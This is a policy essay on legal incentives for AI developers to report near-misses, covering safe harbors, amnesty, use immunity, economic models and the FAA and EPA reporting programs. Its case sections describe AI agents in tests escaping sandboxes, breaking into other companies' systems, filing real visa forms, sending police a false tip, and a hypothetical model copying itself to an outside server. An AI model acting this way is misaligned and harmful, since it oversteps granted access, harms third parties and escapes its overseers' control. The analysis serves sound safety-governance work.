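# Safe harbors, amnesty and use immunity for developers that report AI near-misses

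## AI near-misses and why developers may keep them quiet

Safe harbors, amnesties and use immunity are legal protections for people and companies that report their own failures. A safe harbor is a standing rule that shields conduct from a specified legal consequence if the reporter meets certain conditions. An amnesty is an offer not to punish past conduct that someone discloses before a deadline. Under use immunity, the authorities promise not to use the report as evidence against whoever made it, but they can still build a case from other evidence. Governments have used these protections in aviation, in tax collection and against price-fixing cartels, where the people who report know things the authorities would otherwise learn late or never.

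AI development fits that description. Developers, the companies that train and test advanced AI models, run their tests on their own machines and keep the logs. When a test goes badly wrong and staff catch it in time, a few dozen employees may be the only people who know. Telling a regulator can bring a fine, a lawsuit and bad publicity, while staying silent may have no consequences for the developer. But silence leaves other developers to repeat the mistake and governments to write rules without knowing about it. Whether legal protection can change that choice became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when several developers had to decide what to disclose and to whom.

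### What counts as a near-miss

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm or crossed a red line but did not, because someone stopped it or it failed on its own. An incident is an event that caused harm. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm.

OpenAI had a hazard, a near-miss and an incident in 2026. The hazard was an undiscovered security flaw in software that its test environment relied on. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was a near-miss because apparently no one was harmed. The incident came in July, when agents got out again and broke into another company.

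Whether an AI event counts as a hazard or an incident depends on proof of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI events into these two classes. One entry, OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), describes a weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant that exposed corporate files to attackers. The OECD labels it an "incident" on the ground that the malfunction directly led to the theft of data. If the researchers who found the flaw had done so before any attacker, "hazard" would be the better label.

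A red line is a behavior or use of AI that states have agreed, or might agree, to prohibit outright. Whether a system crosses one depends on what it does, regardless of the outcome. For example, a commonly proposed red line would prohibit a model from copying itself to a server outside its developer's control, even if the copy sat idle and harmed nobody. The theft of corporate files through a faulty assistant does a lot of harm, but states are unlikely to draw a red line that covers it.

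US officials have begun to use different terms. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary guidance on handling problems during AI training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the agencies call it a "control incident" when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A "control near-miss" falls short of that but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An escape that staff caught before it did any damage can therefore be a control incident under this guidance, even though it is a near-miss under definitions based on harm and red lines.

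### How the cases of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of hacking skill broke out of an isolated environment and took test answers from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and was the first to announce it. It disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile tracing odd activity on its own network. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then realized that the two companies were looking at the same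 event. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

OpenAI also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but that the definition arguably leaves out a hack that causes no death, injury or serious damage to property or critical infrastructure. The paper also finds no US federal law that clearly required a report, and no AI breakout so far that clearly met the thresholds in state law.

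After the May sightings, another warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Near-miss reports carry this kind of information, but the signals stayed inside the company until there was a victim. It is not known whether an outside reader of those signals would have prevented the July incident.

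OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic began a review on July 23, and within a day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during tests. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it went through 141,006 test runs, told the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had noticed nothing, and without the review the victims might never have known. It was again unclear whether the law required Anthropic to notify them. All fifty states have laws on breaches of personal data, but Anthropic's account leaves open whether the several hundred database rows that one model reached contained any.

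All three cases ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, where a misconfiguration had left a live internet connection. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports Irregular's position that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had the same problem and that it told all four in late July. Anthropic says it found its own cases and told Irregular. The four companies then disclosed their cases publicly and separately. Meta confirmed its case in a statement in early August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes that statement and details The Information obtained from unnamed sources.

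Google was the last to disclose. It learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Willison (2026) relays Google's reasoning that the model had harmed none of the companies and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was real. No law clearly required Google to do more. This reasoning is coherent, but under that standard almost no near-miss would become public.

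The disclosure that drew the sharpest official response involved hardly any damage. A Claude model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, filing one visa application in May 2026 and nineteen in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on October 8, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems. In a related case, another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic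 discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account.

Merken and Scarcella (2026) had concluded three weeks earlier, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that US law contained no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. On October 9, after Anthropic had given notification, the White House declared that notification was "not optional".

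| Case | From event to developer's discovery | From discovery to public disclosure | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About a week | One day | The victim's own announcement |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Up to three months | Six days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's three intrusions | Two to three months | About seven weeks | A newspaper's inquiry |
| False homicide tip | 72 days | 11 days | No outside prompt known |
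| Visa applications | One to five months | Up to two weeks | No outside prompt known |

In every row, the developer took longer to discover the event than to disclose it. A legal reward for prompt reporting directly affects only the time between discovery and disclosure. It may also affect the time to discovery, since a developer that fears what its logs contain has less reason to search them. Anthropic chose to run its July review, and a company that expected a worse reaction to the results could have chosen not to.

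These are also, necessarily, the cases that came out. They give no basis for estimating how many did not.

### Reasons for silence

Developers may keep near-misses quiet because they fear official penalties, and in 2026 the uncertainty about those penalties was probably as discouraging as their size. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, replied that it would not tolerate late notice, weak repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". Curi and colleagues observed that the statement did not specify the penalties. A developer that had never looked for such cases would have avoided that rebuke. Developers are also exposed under older law. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for concealing known dangers, and that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly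 allowed its system to commit a crime.

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer remarks that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value such a record as highly as a safety researcher would. OpenAI's admission about its early signals, for example, helps other developers decide when to halt a test, but it also helps anyone who wants to prove that OpenAI had notice of the danger. By the time OpenAI published it, Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company.

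Disclosing a near-miss can quickly damage a developer's reputation. Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the event raised "fundamental questions" about the company's safeguards. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", although Anthropic had known about the tip for only nine or ten days of that time. Staying silent can also damage a developer's reputation, but only if the incident becomes public. When Google's case emerged, Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, could present the company as one of the last to admit a lapse.

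Delay is harder to assess, because much of it comes from fixing the problem and would occur without any report. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and postponed its Astra model. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A developer that kept quiet could take the same steps, but it would be free to end them on its own schedule, with no regulator or senator asking whether the repair was complete. In a close race between developers, a few weeks of that freedom are valuable.

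The last reason is that a report can reveal what a model can do or where its defenses are weak. In its July statement, OpenAI disclosed to every reader, including competitors and foreign intelligence services, that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that the two together could find unknown software flaws and chain them in attacks on live targets. Anthropic withheld the names of the government agencies in its October report, citing security and the agencies' requests.

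Exposing a weakness can also lead a developer's own government to restrict its product. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after another company reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) says the report came from researchers at Amazon and that Anthropic, given ninety minutes to comply, suspended both models for all users. Because the report came from outside, the episode is not direct evidence of how officials treat a developer that reports itself. Still, staff at a developer deciding whether to tell the same department about a similar weakness would remember it. There is less evidence that rivals benefit from disclosures. Accounts of the 2026 cases name no competitor or foreign state that exploited one, though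 a state that had done so would be unlikely to publicize it.

### The aviation argument and the stopped copy

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued for protecting such reports in 2023, before these events. He observed that catalogs of AI incidents relied on the news media, which learn of a failure after it has hurt someone, so the catalogs record harm without preventing it. Near-misses show how somebody stopped a serious incident, but only developers and the organizations that use their systems have that information, and they need an incentive to share it. Shrishak's model was aviation, where near-miss reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

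The analogy with aviation is good on the value of the information but weaker on confidentiality. An aviation report with the names removed could have come from any of a great many pilots and controllers, but only a handful of developers build advanced AI. If a report describes a particular kind of model failing a particular kind of test, any competent reader may be able to tell which developer wrote it, and withholding the name would then give that developer very little protection. Developers therefore depend more on the non-punitive part of the bargain, which is what the authorities promise not to do once they know who reported.

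Developers made a run of disclosures in 2026 with no immunity on offer, but in nearly every case someone outside the developer already knew or could have found out. Hugging Face had caught the intruder, a newspaper had Google's story, and the police and the State Department had the false submissions in their files. The best evidence that developers don't need immunity is Anthropic's July review, because the victims had noticed nothing, but even they had logs they could have checked.

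That pressure is absent in a simpler case. During an internal test, a model begins copying itself to an outside server, and staff notice and stop it after forty minutes. No one is harmed, and no one outside the company knows.

This stopped copy is a near-miss on either ground, because a completed copy could have done serious damage and states might well prohibit self-copying outright. It involves no data breach, injured customer or obvious effect on investors, which are the triggers that Merken and Scarcella found in existing US law. The developer's managers can repair the test environment and tell nobody. If they do report it, the most useful part for other developers will be the explanation of why stopping the model took forty minutes, which is also the part a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer would read first.

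## When reporting costs less than concealment

The managers who stopped the copy after forty minutes have to weigh the cost of telling a regulator against the cost of keeping quiet. Suppose they care only about the developer's expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. If they report, the developer pays any penalty the law still imposes on a reporter, *s*, plus collateral costs, *c*, which are the costs of reporting other than official penalties, namely lawsuits, lost customers, delayed products and help to rivals.

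If they conceal the event, the developer pays nothing unless it comes out, perhaps through a whistleblower, a leaked log or a subpoena in some other case. Let *p* be the probability of that. The developer then pays a penalty *F* and collateral costs *d*, which will usually exceed *c* because customers and courts now have a cover-up to consider as well as a fault. The expected cost of concealment is *p*(*F* + *d*), so the developer reports if

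*s* + *c* < *p*(*F* + *d*).

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Let *p* be 0.05, *F* $20 million, *d* $60 million and *c* $10 million. The expected cost of concealment is then 0.05 × ($20 million + $60 million), or $4 million. Suppose the government offers transactional immunity, a promise not to penalize the reported event, whatever the source of the evidence. That makes *s* zero, but the developer still faces $10 million in collateral costs if it reports. Staying silent saves it $6 million on average, and the government has no further penalty to waive.

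Full immunity works only if at least one other term also changes. The table gives the break-even value for each term, with the others held constant.

| Term | In the example | Developer reports under full immunity if |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral costs of reporting, *c* | $10 million | below $4 million |
| Chance that a concealed event comes out, *p* | 0.05 | above 0.125 |
| Penalty for a concealed event, *F* | $20 million | above $140 million |
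| Collateral costs of a concealed event, *d* | $60 million | above $180 million |

The penalty has to rise sevenfold but the chance of exposure only two and a half times, because a higher *p* also makes the developer more likely to pay *d*. Smaller changes can work in combination. If *c* fell to $6 million and *p* rose to 0.08, concealment would cost $6.4 million, so the developer would report.

The example favors immunity by assuming that outsiders punish an exposed near-miss six times as hard as a confessed one. If customers and plaintiffs reacted the same way to both, *d* would equal *c*, and full immunity would work only if *c* were below about $1.05 million. It is hard to tell from the reactions in 2026 how large the difference is. Meta received a senator's letter within two days of disclosing, and Google received bad press for disclosing late.

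### What a reporter should pay

The standard economic argument for leniency toward people who report themselves comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their basic model, each person decides whether to commit an act that benefits him and harms others. An authority examines a random share of the population and fines the offenders it finds. Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders confess and pay a smaller, certain charge instead. An offender will confess if that charge is no higher than his expected fine from staying silent, *pF*, so the authority sets the charge at that level. In the example, the charge would be 5% of $20 million, or $1 million.

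An offender's expected penalty is the same as before, so deterrence is unchanged. But the authority no longer has to examine anyone who has confessed. If 200 of 1,000 firms have offended and all 200 confess, and the authority examines 5% of the rest, it carries out 40 examinations instead of 50. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they face a certain penalty instead of a chance of a larger one.

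Kaplow and Shavell point out that their result changes little when harm is a matter of chance and the firm reports it after it occurs, as when a company takes precautions against toxic discharges and reports those that happen anyway. A developer that has had a near-miss is in a similar position.

The savings depend on confessions being cheap to process, because the authority has to process every one, whereas without confessions it would deal only with the offenders it caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, when *p* is 0.05, the scheme saves money only if an examination costs more than nineteen times as much as processing a confession. That is unlikely for driving offenses but quite plausible for a search through an AI developer's test records.

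Kaplow and Shavell's model has no collateral costs. If we add them as *c*, *s* + *c* would have to equal $4 million to keep the developer's expected cost unchanged. With *c* at $10 million, *s* would have to be minus $6 million, so the regulator would have to pay the developer to report. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a note that rewards for telling the truth might improve on their scheme, but they exclude rewards as contrary to actual practice. Rewards would be especially awkward for near-misses because only the developer knows its collateral costs. If *c* were really $3 million and the regulator paid $6 million, the developer would gain $3 million from every near-miss.

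A single charge for all reporters also works poorly because some events are easier to hide than others. Kaplow and Shavell note that even under a sensible scheme, some people stay silent because they know detection is unlikely. Only a few employees saw the stopped copy, so its chance of coming out might be 1%, which makes the expected penalty $200,000. A $1 million charge designed for the average event would be five times that. Companies would report events that were fairly likely to surface anyway, but not the ones that nobody else could find. This favors a very low charge, or none, for events that leave no trace outside the company. Little deterrence would be lost, since the expected penalty for hidden events is already low.

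For AI, saving on examinations is probably a smaller benefit than getting problems fixed early. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studied violations that firms can clean up afterwards. In his model, firms that report always clean up when it is worthwhile, but firms that stay silent do so only if the authority catches them. AI developers differ from these firms because they have their own reasons to repair a leaky test environment and can do so in secret. Reporting makes more difference to cleanup when the repair needs someone else's help. If the copying model had left files on another company's server or picked up that company's passwords, the developer could not finish the cleanup without telling somebody.

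### Whether immunity invites carelessness

The main theoretical objection to immunity is that it creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the consequences. If a developer faces no penalty for the near-misses it reports, it has less reason to prevent them.

We can test this objection with the reporting condition. A near-miss costs the developer whichever is cheaper, reporting or concealment. In the original example the developer conceals with or without immunity, so a near-miss costs it $4 million either way. Immunity there produces neither carelessness nor reports. Now let *c* be only $1 million. With immunity the developer reports, and a near-miss costs it $1 million instead of $4 million. A precaution that costs $2 million for each near-miss it prevents is then no longer worth buying. The objection is therefore right when immunity leads the developer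 to report. Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to charge the reporter almost all of the difference, here just under $3 million, so that it still reports but has nearly as much reason to be careful as before.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) give the most developed recent version of the objection in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*. They consider a firm that profits from misconduct even after paying its fines. They prove that if the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, a discount for self-reporting never reduces harm and may increase it. The firm reports only if the discount makes reporting cheaper than staying silent, and that saving makes the misconduct more profitable.

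When misconduct continues over time, a discount on the fine for self-reporting makes the firm stop sooner but do more harm until then. In Admati and colleagues' numerical example, the authorities have a 40% chance of discovering the misconduct in each period, and the fine takes two-thirds of the profits from it. With a 50% discount, the firm offends for two periods and reports at the start of the third. Before reporting, it nearly triples the level of harmful activity, and total expected harm rises by about 17%. A 90% discount raises harm by 47%, but if fines are a quarter as large, it lowers harm by 1.5%.

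These findings are compatible with Kaplow and Shavell's. In Admati and colleagues' example, the authorities always catch the firm in the end, so the firm should expect the full fine, and Kaplow and Shavell's rule would allow almost no discount. The danger comes from offering more leniency than the authorities need to. Admati and colleagues describe a policy of federal prosecutors in Manhattan that seems open to this criticism. A company that reports its own fraud can escape prosecution, fines and forfeiture even if whistleblowers or the press have already exposed the fraud. Once an event is public, *p* is 1, and the authorities can gain only cooperation from leniency because they already know the event happened.

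How far this applies to AI depends on what the developer chose. A developer doesn't profit from a model copying itself to an outside server, but it may well profit from the choices that made the attempt possible, such as running tests with a live internet connection or with too few people watching, and it repeats those choices from one test to the next. Immunity for near-misses reduces the penalties it risks by making them. But penalties for harmless near-misses were low or uncertain in 2026, and in Admati and colleagues' example, discounts do the least damage when penalties are like that. They would say the better response to low fines is to raise them.

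Raising the penalty only for concealment would answer much of the objection. Suppose *F* rises slightly above $140 million and reporters keep full immunity. The developer in the original example now reports, and each near-miss costs it $10 million in collateral expenses, compared with $4 million under the old rules. It has more reason to be careful than before, although it never pays a fine. Innes similarly argues that a government can threaten non-reporters with stiffer penalties at no cost, because firms that report never pay them. With a penalty that large, though, a regulator would have to be very sure that a silent developer had known about the event, and a developer that had failed to notice it would look much the same from outside.

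### The option of not looking

A developer can report only the near-misses it finds, but looking for them creates evidence. Monitoring produces alerts, logs and employees who remember them, which all make an event more likely to come out. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed this problem for companies that are criminally liable for their employees' offenses. Monitoring deters some offenses but also helps the authorities find the rest. Suppose a developer has ten containment failures a year, each with a 5% chance of bringing a $20 million penalty, for an expected total of $10 million. If better monitoring cuts the failures to six but raises the chance of a penalty to 20%, the expected total rises to $24 million. Arlen proposed making the fine depend on how much the company had monitored.

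*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) begins with the case of Coors Brewing Company, which carried out an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed, though it would never have known about the emissions without the review.

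Pfaff and Sanchirico show why ordinary fines cannot solve the problem. In their numerical example, a regulator has a 30% chance of detecting a violation if the firm has investigated itself and a 15% chance if it has not. For a firm that has investigated, the right fine is three and a third times the harm, so that the expected fine equals the harm. But a firm that never investigated would then expect to pay only half the harm, so it gains too little from finding problems it could fix. If it does investigate and finds something too expensive to fix, it has only doubled its expected fine. AI developers face this risk when they review old test logs, because many of the events recorded there can no longer be fixed.

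The same effect weakens a safe harbor. Suppose the developer in the original example faces a 5% chance of exposure if it has searched its logs and a 2% chance if it has not. Its expected cost is $4 million if it conceals a near-miss it knows about, but only $1.6 million if it never finds out. A safe harbor that cut the cost of reporting to $3 million would persuade a developer that already knew about a near-miss to report it, but would give other developers no financial reason to search for one. Developers have other reasons to search, above all the wish to prevent something worse. Anthropic carried out its July review without a promise of immunity, though a company under more financial pressure might do less.

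In principle, the remedy is a higher fine for firms that did not look for violations. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, it would be six and two-thirds times the harm, double the fine for firms that did. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using observable signs, such as how the regulator detected the violation. They suppose that 70% of the self-investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20% of the others. The regulator can then charge a lower fine when such a document led to detection and eight times the harm when none did. The article puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but its percentages produce the intended average fines only if the lower fine is one and a third times the harm. For AI, this approach would mean treating an internal alert about a near-miss partly as evidence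 in the developer's favor. Courts and the press tend to treat such an alert as evidence against the company, because it proves that the company knew about the problem.

Disclosure can also be a sign of effort, since a firm has to investigate before it has anything verifiable to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that this sign is as reliable as it looks, because a firm might disclose its milder violations in the hope that the regulator will then leave the serious ones alone. The regulator would also have to keep its ability to investigate, to make its threats credible and because some firms will still have nothing to disclose.

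The most direct alternative is to require the monitoring. Admati and colleagues compare the two approaches in another version of their example, in which a compliance program raises the chance of detection in each period from 40% to 60%. If the firm adopts the program voluntarily in return for 40% off its fines, expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the government requires the program and gives no discount, expected harm falls to 5.1. They cite American power plants, which must report key pollutants every hour and face penalties if they lack a working system for doing so. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to log their tests and review the logs. A regulator could check that the logs exist much more easily than it could find an unrecorded near-miss.

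Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose high penalties, with reductions for firms that monitor themselves, investigate and report. Even a firm that did everything right would pay damages equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Without that liability, they argue, firms would do too much of the risky activity because others would bear part of the harm. The proposal is harder to apply to near-misses, which cause no serious harm. A regulator would have to estimate the expected harm from such events, and that estimate would be very rough for a model copying itself to an outside server.

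### Risk, managers, repetition and warnings

The reporting condition assumes that a developer treats a 5% chance of losing $80 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $4 million. A company that $80 million would ruin might pay more than $4 million to avoid that risk, which favors reporting. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are worth $30 million, its expected loss from concealment is at most $1.5 million, and its creditors and victims bear the rest. For small developers, caution therefore favors reporting while limited liability favors concealment, and either effect could be larger.

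The condition also treats the developer as one decision-maker, but in practice particular managers decide whether to report, and their incentives differ from the company's. A manager who expects to lose her job over a report may conceal an event that the company would be better off reporting, especially if she may have left by the time it is likely to surface. Personal fines could change her incentives, but Admati and colleagues argue that shareholders can undo them. If silence is profitable, the company can offer to cover the manager's fine or insure her against it, and such arrangements are routine. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers to the fullest extent that Delaware law permits. That law excludes deliberate crimes, but only after a final judgment, which is rare. Criminal penalties are harder to shift to the company, though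 prosecutors often struggle to win convictions.

Developers deal with the same regulators year after year, which can make reporting cheaper than concealment. Suppose a developer conceals ten near-misses, each with an independent 5% chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one is discovered is about 40%. If the investigation that follows uncovers the other nine, and the developer pays in full for all ten, its expected cost is about $320 million. Reporting all ten under full immunity would have cost $100 million. A developer that expects many near-misses therefore has much more reason to report than the single case suggests, provided that investigators would find the others.

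Regulators can give developers a further reason to report by treating those that do more leniently later. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, modeled a regulator that is more lenient in future with firms that police themselves, and found that this increases auditing, cleanup and disclosure. If reporting instead led to closer inspection of the developer, the effect would presumably be the opposite. Her result is theoretical, and the record of environmental self-disclosure programs is a better guide to how firms respond.

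The condition also leaves out the benefit of a warning to everyone else, because the developer receives little of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, calls for the insurance industry to build a shared incident database and for the US government to run a voluntary, anonymized one and make reporting to it easier. It notes that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw can affect many users at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favors reporting systems for harm that occurs after release, partly so that regulators can see where their existing powers fall short. Reports of near-misses in testing could serve the same purpose.

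Part of a report's cost to the developer is that it may help rivals avoid the same failure. Suppose the stopped copy exposed a flaw in a test environment that three other developers were using, and a warning would spare each of them an expected loss of $5 million. The report would be worth $15 million to them, but it would still cost the first developer $6 million more than silence.

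## Immunity from penalties in return for a timely report

A government that wants developers to share such warnings can start by offering to waive some or all of the penalty for those that report, since it controls the penalty directly. It has to decide how long the offer lasts and how much of the penalty to waive.

A safe harbor is permanent, so companies know about it before they act, and it can affect how careful they are as well as whether they report. An unexpected amnesty cannot have made anyone careless, but it does not cover later events.

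Either kind of offer can waive the whole penalty or only part of it, and a partial waiver may be too small to induce a report. In the earlier example, a developer that conceals a near-miss expects to lose $4 million, and the full fine is $20 million. A 75% discount leaves a fine of $5 million, so the developer stays silent even if reporting has no other drawback.

### The aviation waiver

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to someone else, and by August it had arranged for NASA to collect and analyze the reports. NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot punish pilots. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and call the resulting Aviation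 Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. It now receives on the order of 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Suppose a pilot drifts below her assigned altitude and sends NASA a report. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries her name, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and removes identifying details from the rest. If the FAA learns of the error from another source, such as a controller, it can still bring a case and find that she broke the rules. But if she produces the stamped strip and meets the program's conditions, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her certificate.

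To avoid a penalty, the reporter must show that she filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached, and tells people not to send it such reports.

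The waiver works like insurance. The pilot reveals nothing about herself to the regulator, so she gives up little more than the time it takes to write the report. If the FAA catches her, she faces no penalty. In the reporting condition, *c* is close to zero, so even a small chance of a penalty makes the form worth filing. This probably explains much of the system's volume. An AI developer is easier to identify, so it would give up more for the same protection.

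The violation is still recorded, and the waiver requires five years without one, so a pilot who has used it cannot use it again for another five years. She can keep filing reports in that time, but they won't protect her from a penalty.

Pilots cannot always tell in advance whether they qualify. A federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but had broken a rule deliberately (the ruling is on Justia). The text makes that result easy to predict, but Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a harder case. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that an airman had not acted deliberately but ruled that the conduct was not inadvertent either, so the airman got no waiver. Many AI near-misses would be similarly hard to classify, since a developer may deliberately run a test with a live internet connection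 without intending what the model then does. Where to draw the line between deliberate and inadvertent conduct is a question for just culture.

### The Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals mostly with companies, and it expects them to identify themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) traces EPA's Audit Policy to cases like that of Coors, a brewer that faced fines over what its own review had found. Several states responded with laws that kept companies' audits secret or gave the companies immunity. EPA opposed those laws and issued its own policy in 1995.

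The revised version, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a civil penalty into two parts. The economic benefit is what the company gained by breaking the rule, for instance by delaying an equipment purchase. The rest, which EPA calls the gravity-based penalty, is punishment. A company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. A company that meets all of them except systematic discovery, which requires finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system, gets a 75% reduction in that penalty. EPA also generally will not recommend criminal charges against a company that meets the other eight conditions, but it may recommend charges against individuals. The Justice Department makes the final decision. The full waiver and its nine conditions were still in force when EPA (2021) summarized them.

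EPA reserves the right to collect the economic benefit of a violation even from a company that meets every condition. Otherwise a company could delay an expensive repair, report the violation later and keep the savings. This partly answers the objection that immunity makes misconduct more profitable. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the money it saved by having too few people watch its tests, though that would be harder to calculate than the savings from a delayed repair.

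Neither the FAA nor EPA gives those who report a right they can enforce in court. The FAA's circular does not have the force of law, and EPA reserves the right to depart from its policy in a particular case. Pilots and factory owners can look at decades of earlier cases to see whether the agencies keep their word, but the first AI developer to use a similar scheme would have no such record.

### What the conditions prevent and whom they deter

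Each of EPA's conditions prevents an abuse but also gives some companies a reason not to report. The table combines related conditions and adds EPA's limits on relief from prosecution.

| Condition | Abuse it prevents | Company it may deter |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose in writing within 21 days of discovery | Waiting to see whether anyone finds out | One still working out what happened |
| Discover the violation voluntarily, without legally required monitoring | Claiming credit for what the law made visible | One whose monitoring is mostly compulsory |
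| Disclose before an inspection, a complaint or a whistleblower's report | Confessing only when caught | One that suspects an employee has already gone to the regulator |
| Disclose fully and cooperate | Admitting only the harmless part | One that fears lawsuits over the details |
| Correct the violation within 60 days, remedy any harm and act to prevent a recurrence | Collecting immunity and carrying on | One that does not yet know how to fix the problem |
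| No closely related violation at the site in three years, or as part of a company-wide pattern in five | Treating immunity as a license | One with a stubborn problem |
| No serious harm, possible imminent and substantial endangerment, or breach of an order | Escaping punishment for the worst cases | One whose violation was nearly a disaster |
| For relief from prosecution, no conscious involvement or willful blindness among senior managers | Planning the violation and the confession together | One whose managers had seen earlier warnings |
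| For the full waiver, systematic discovery | Getting full credit for a lucky find | A small company without an audit program |

Requiring a company to disclose a violation before anyone else reports it avoids the weakness that Admati and colleagues found in the Manhattan prosecutors' policy. It can also disqualify a company that acts in good faith, for example if an employee reports a violation to EPA while managers are still drafting their own disclosure.

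EPA has been much more lenient about serious harm than the text of its policy suggests. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused relief fewer than a dozen times because of serious harm or endangerment, according to agency figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. One of those cases involved an employee's death, and another a release that forced people nearby to evacuate. It is hard to say how many companies never came forward because they read the exclusion and assumed it applied to them.

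### Whether companies disclosed anything important

EPA's evidence for the policy was its popularity. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of the users who answered a survey said they would use the policy again. But the survey covered only companies that had chosen to disclose, and the number of disclosures doesn't show how serious the violations were.

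Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 that EPA pursued through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of the others. The average fine, before any discount for disclosure, was $5,674 per violation under the Audit Policy, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and more than $500,000 in civil court cases.

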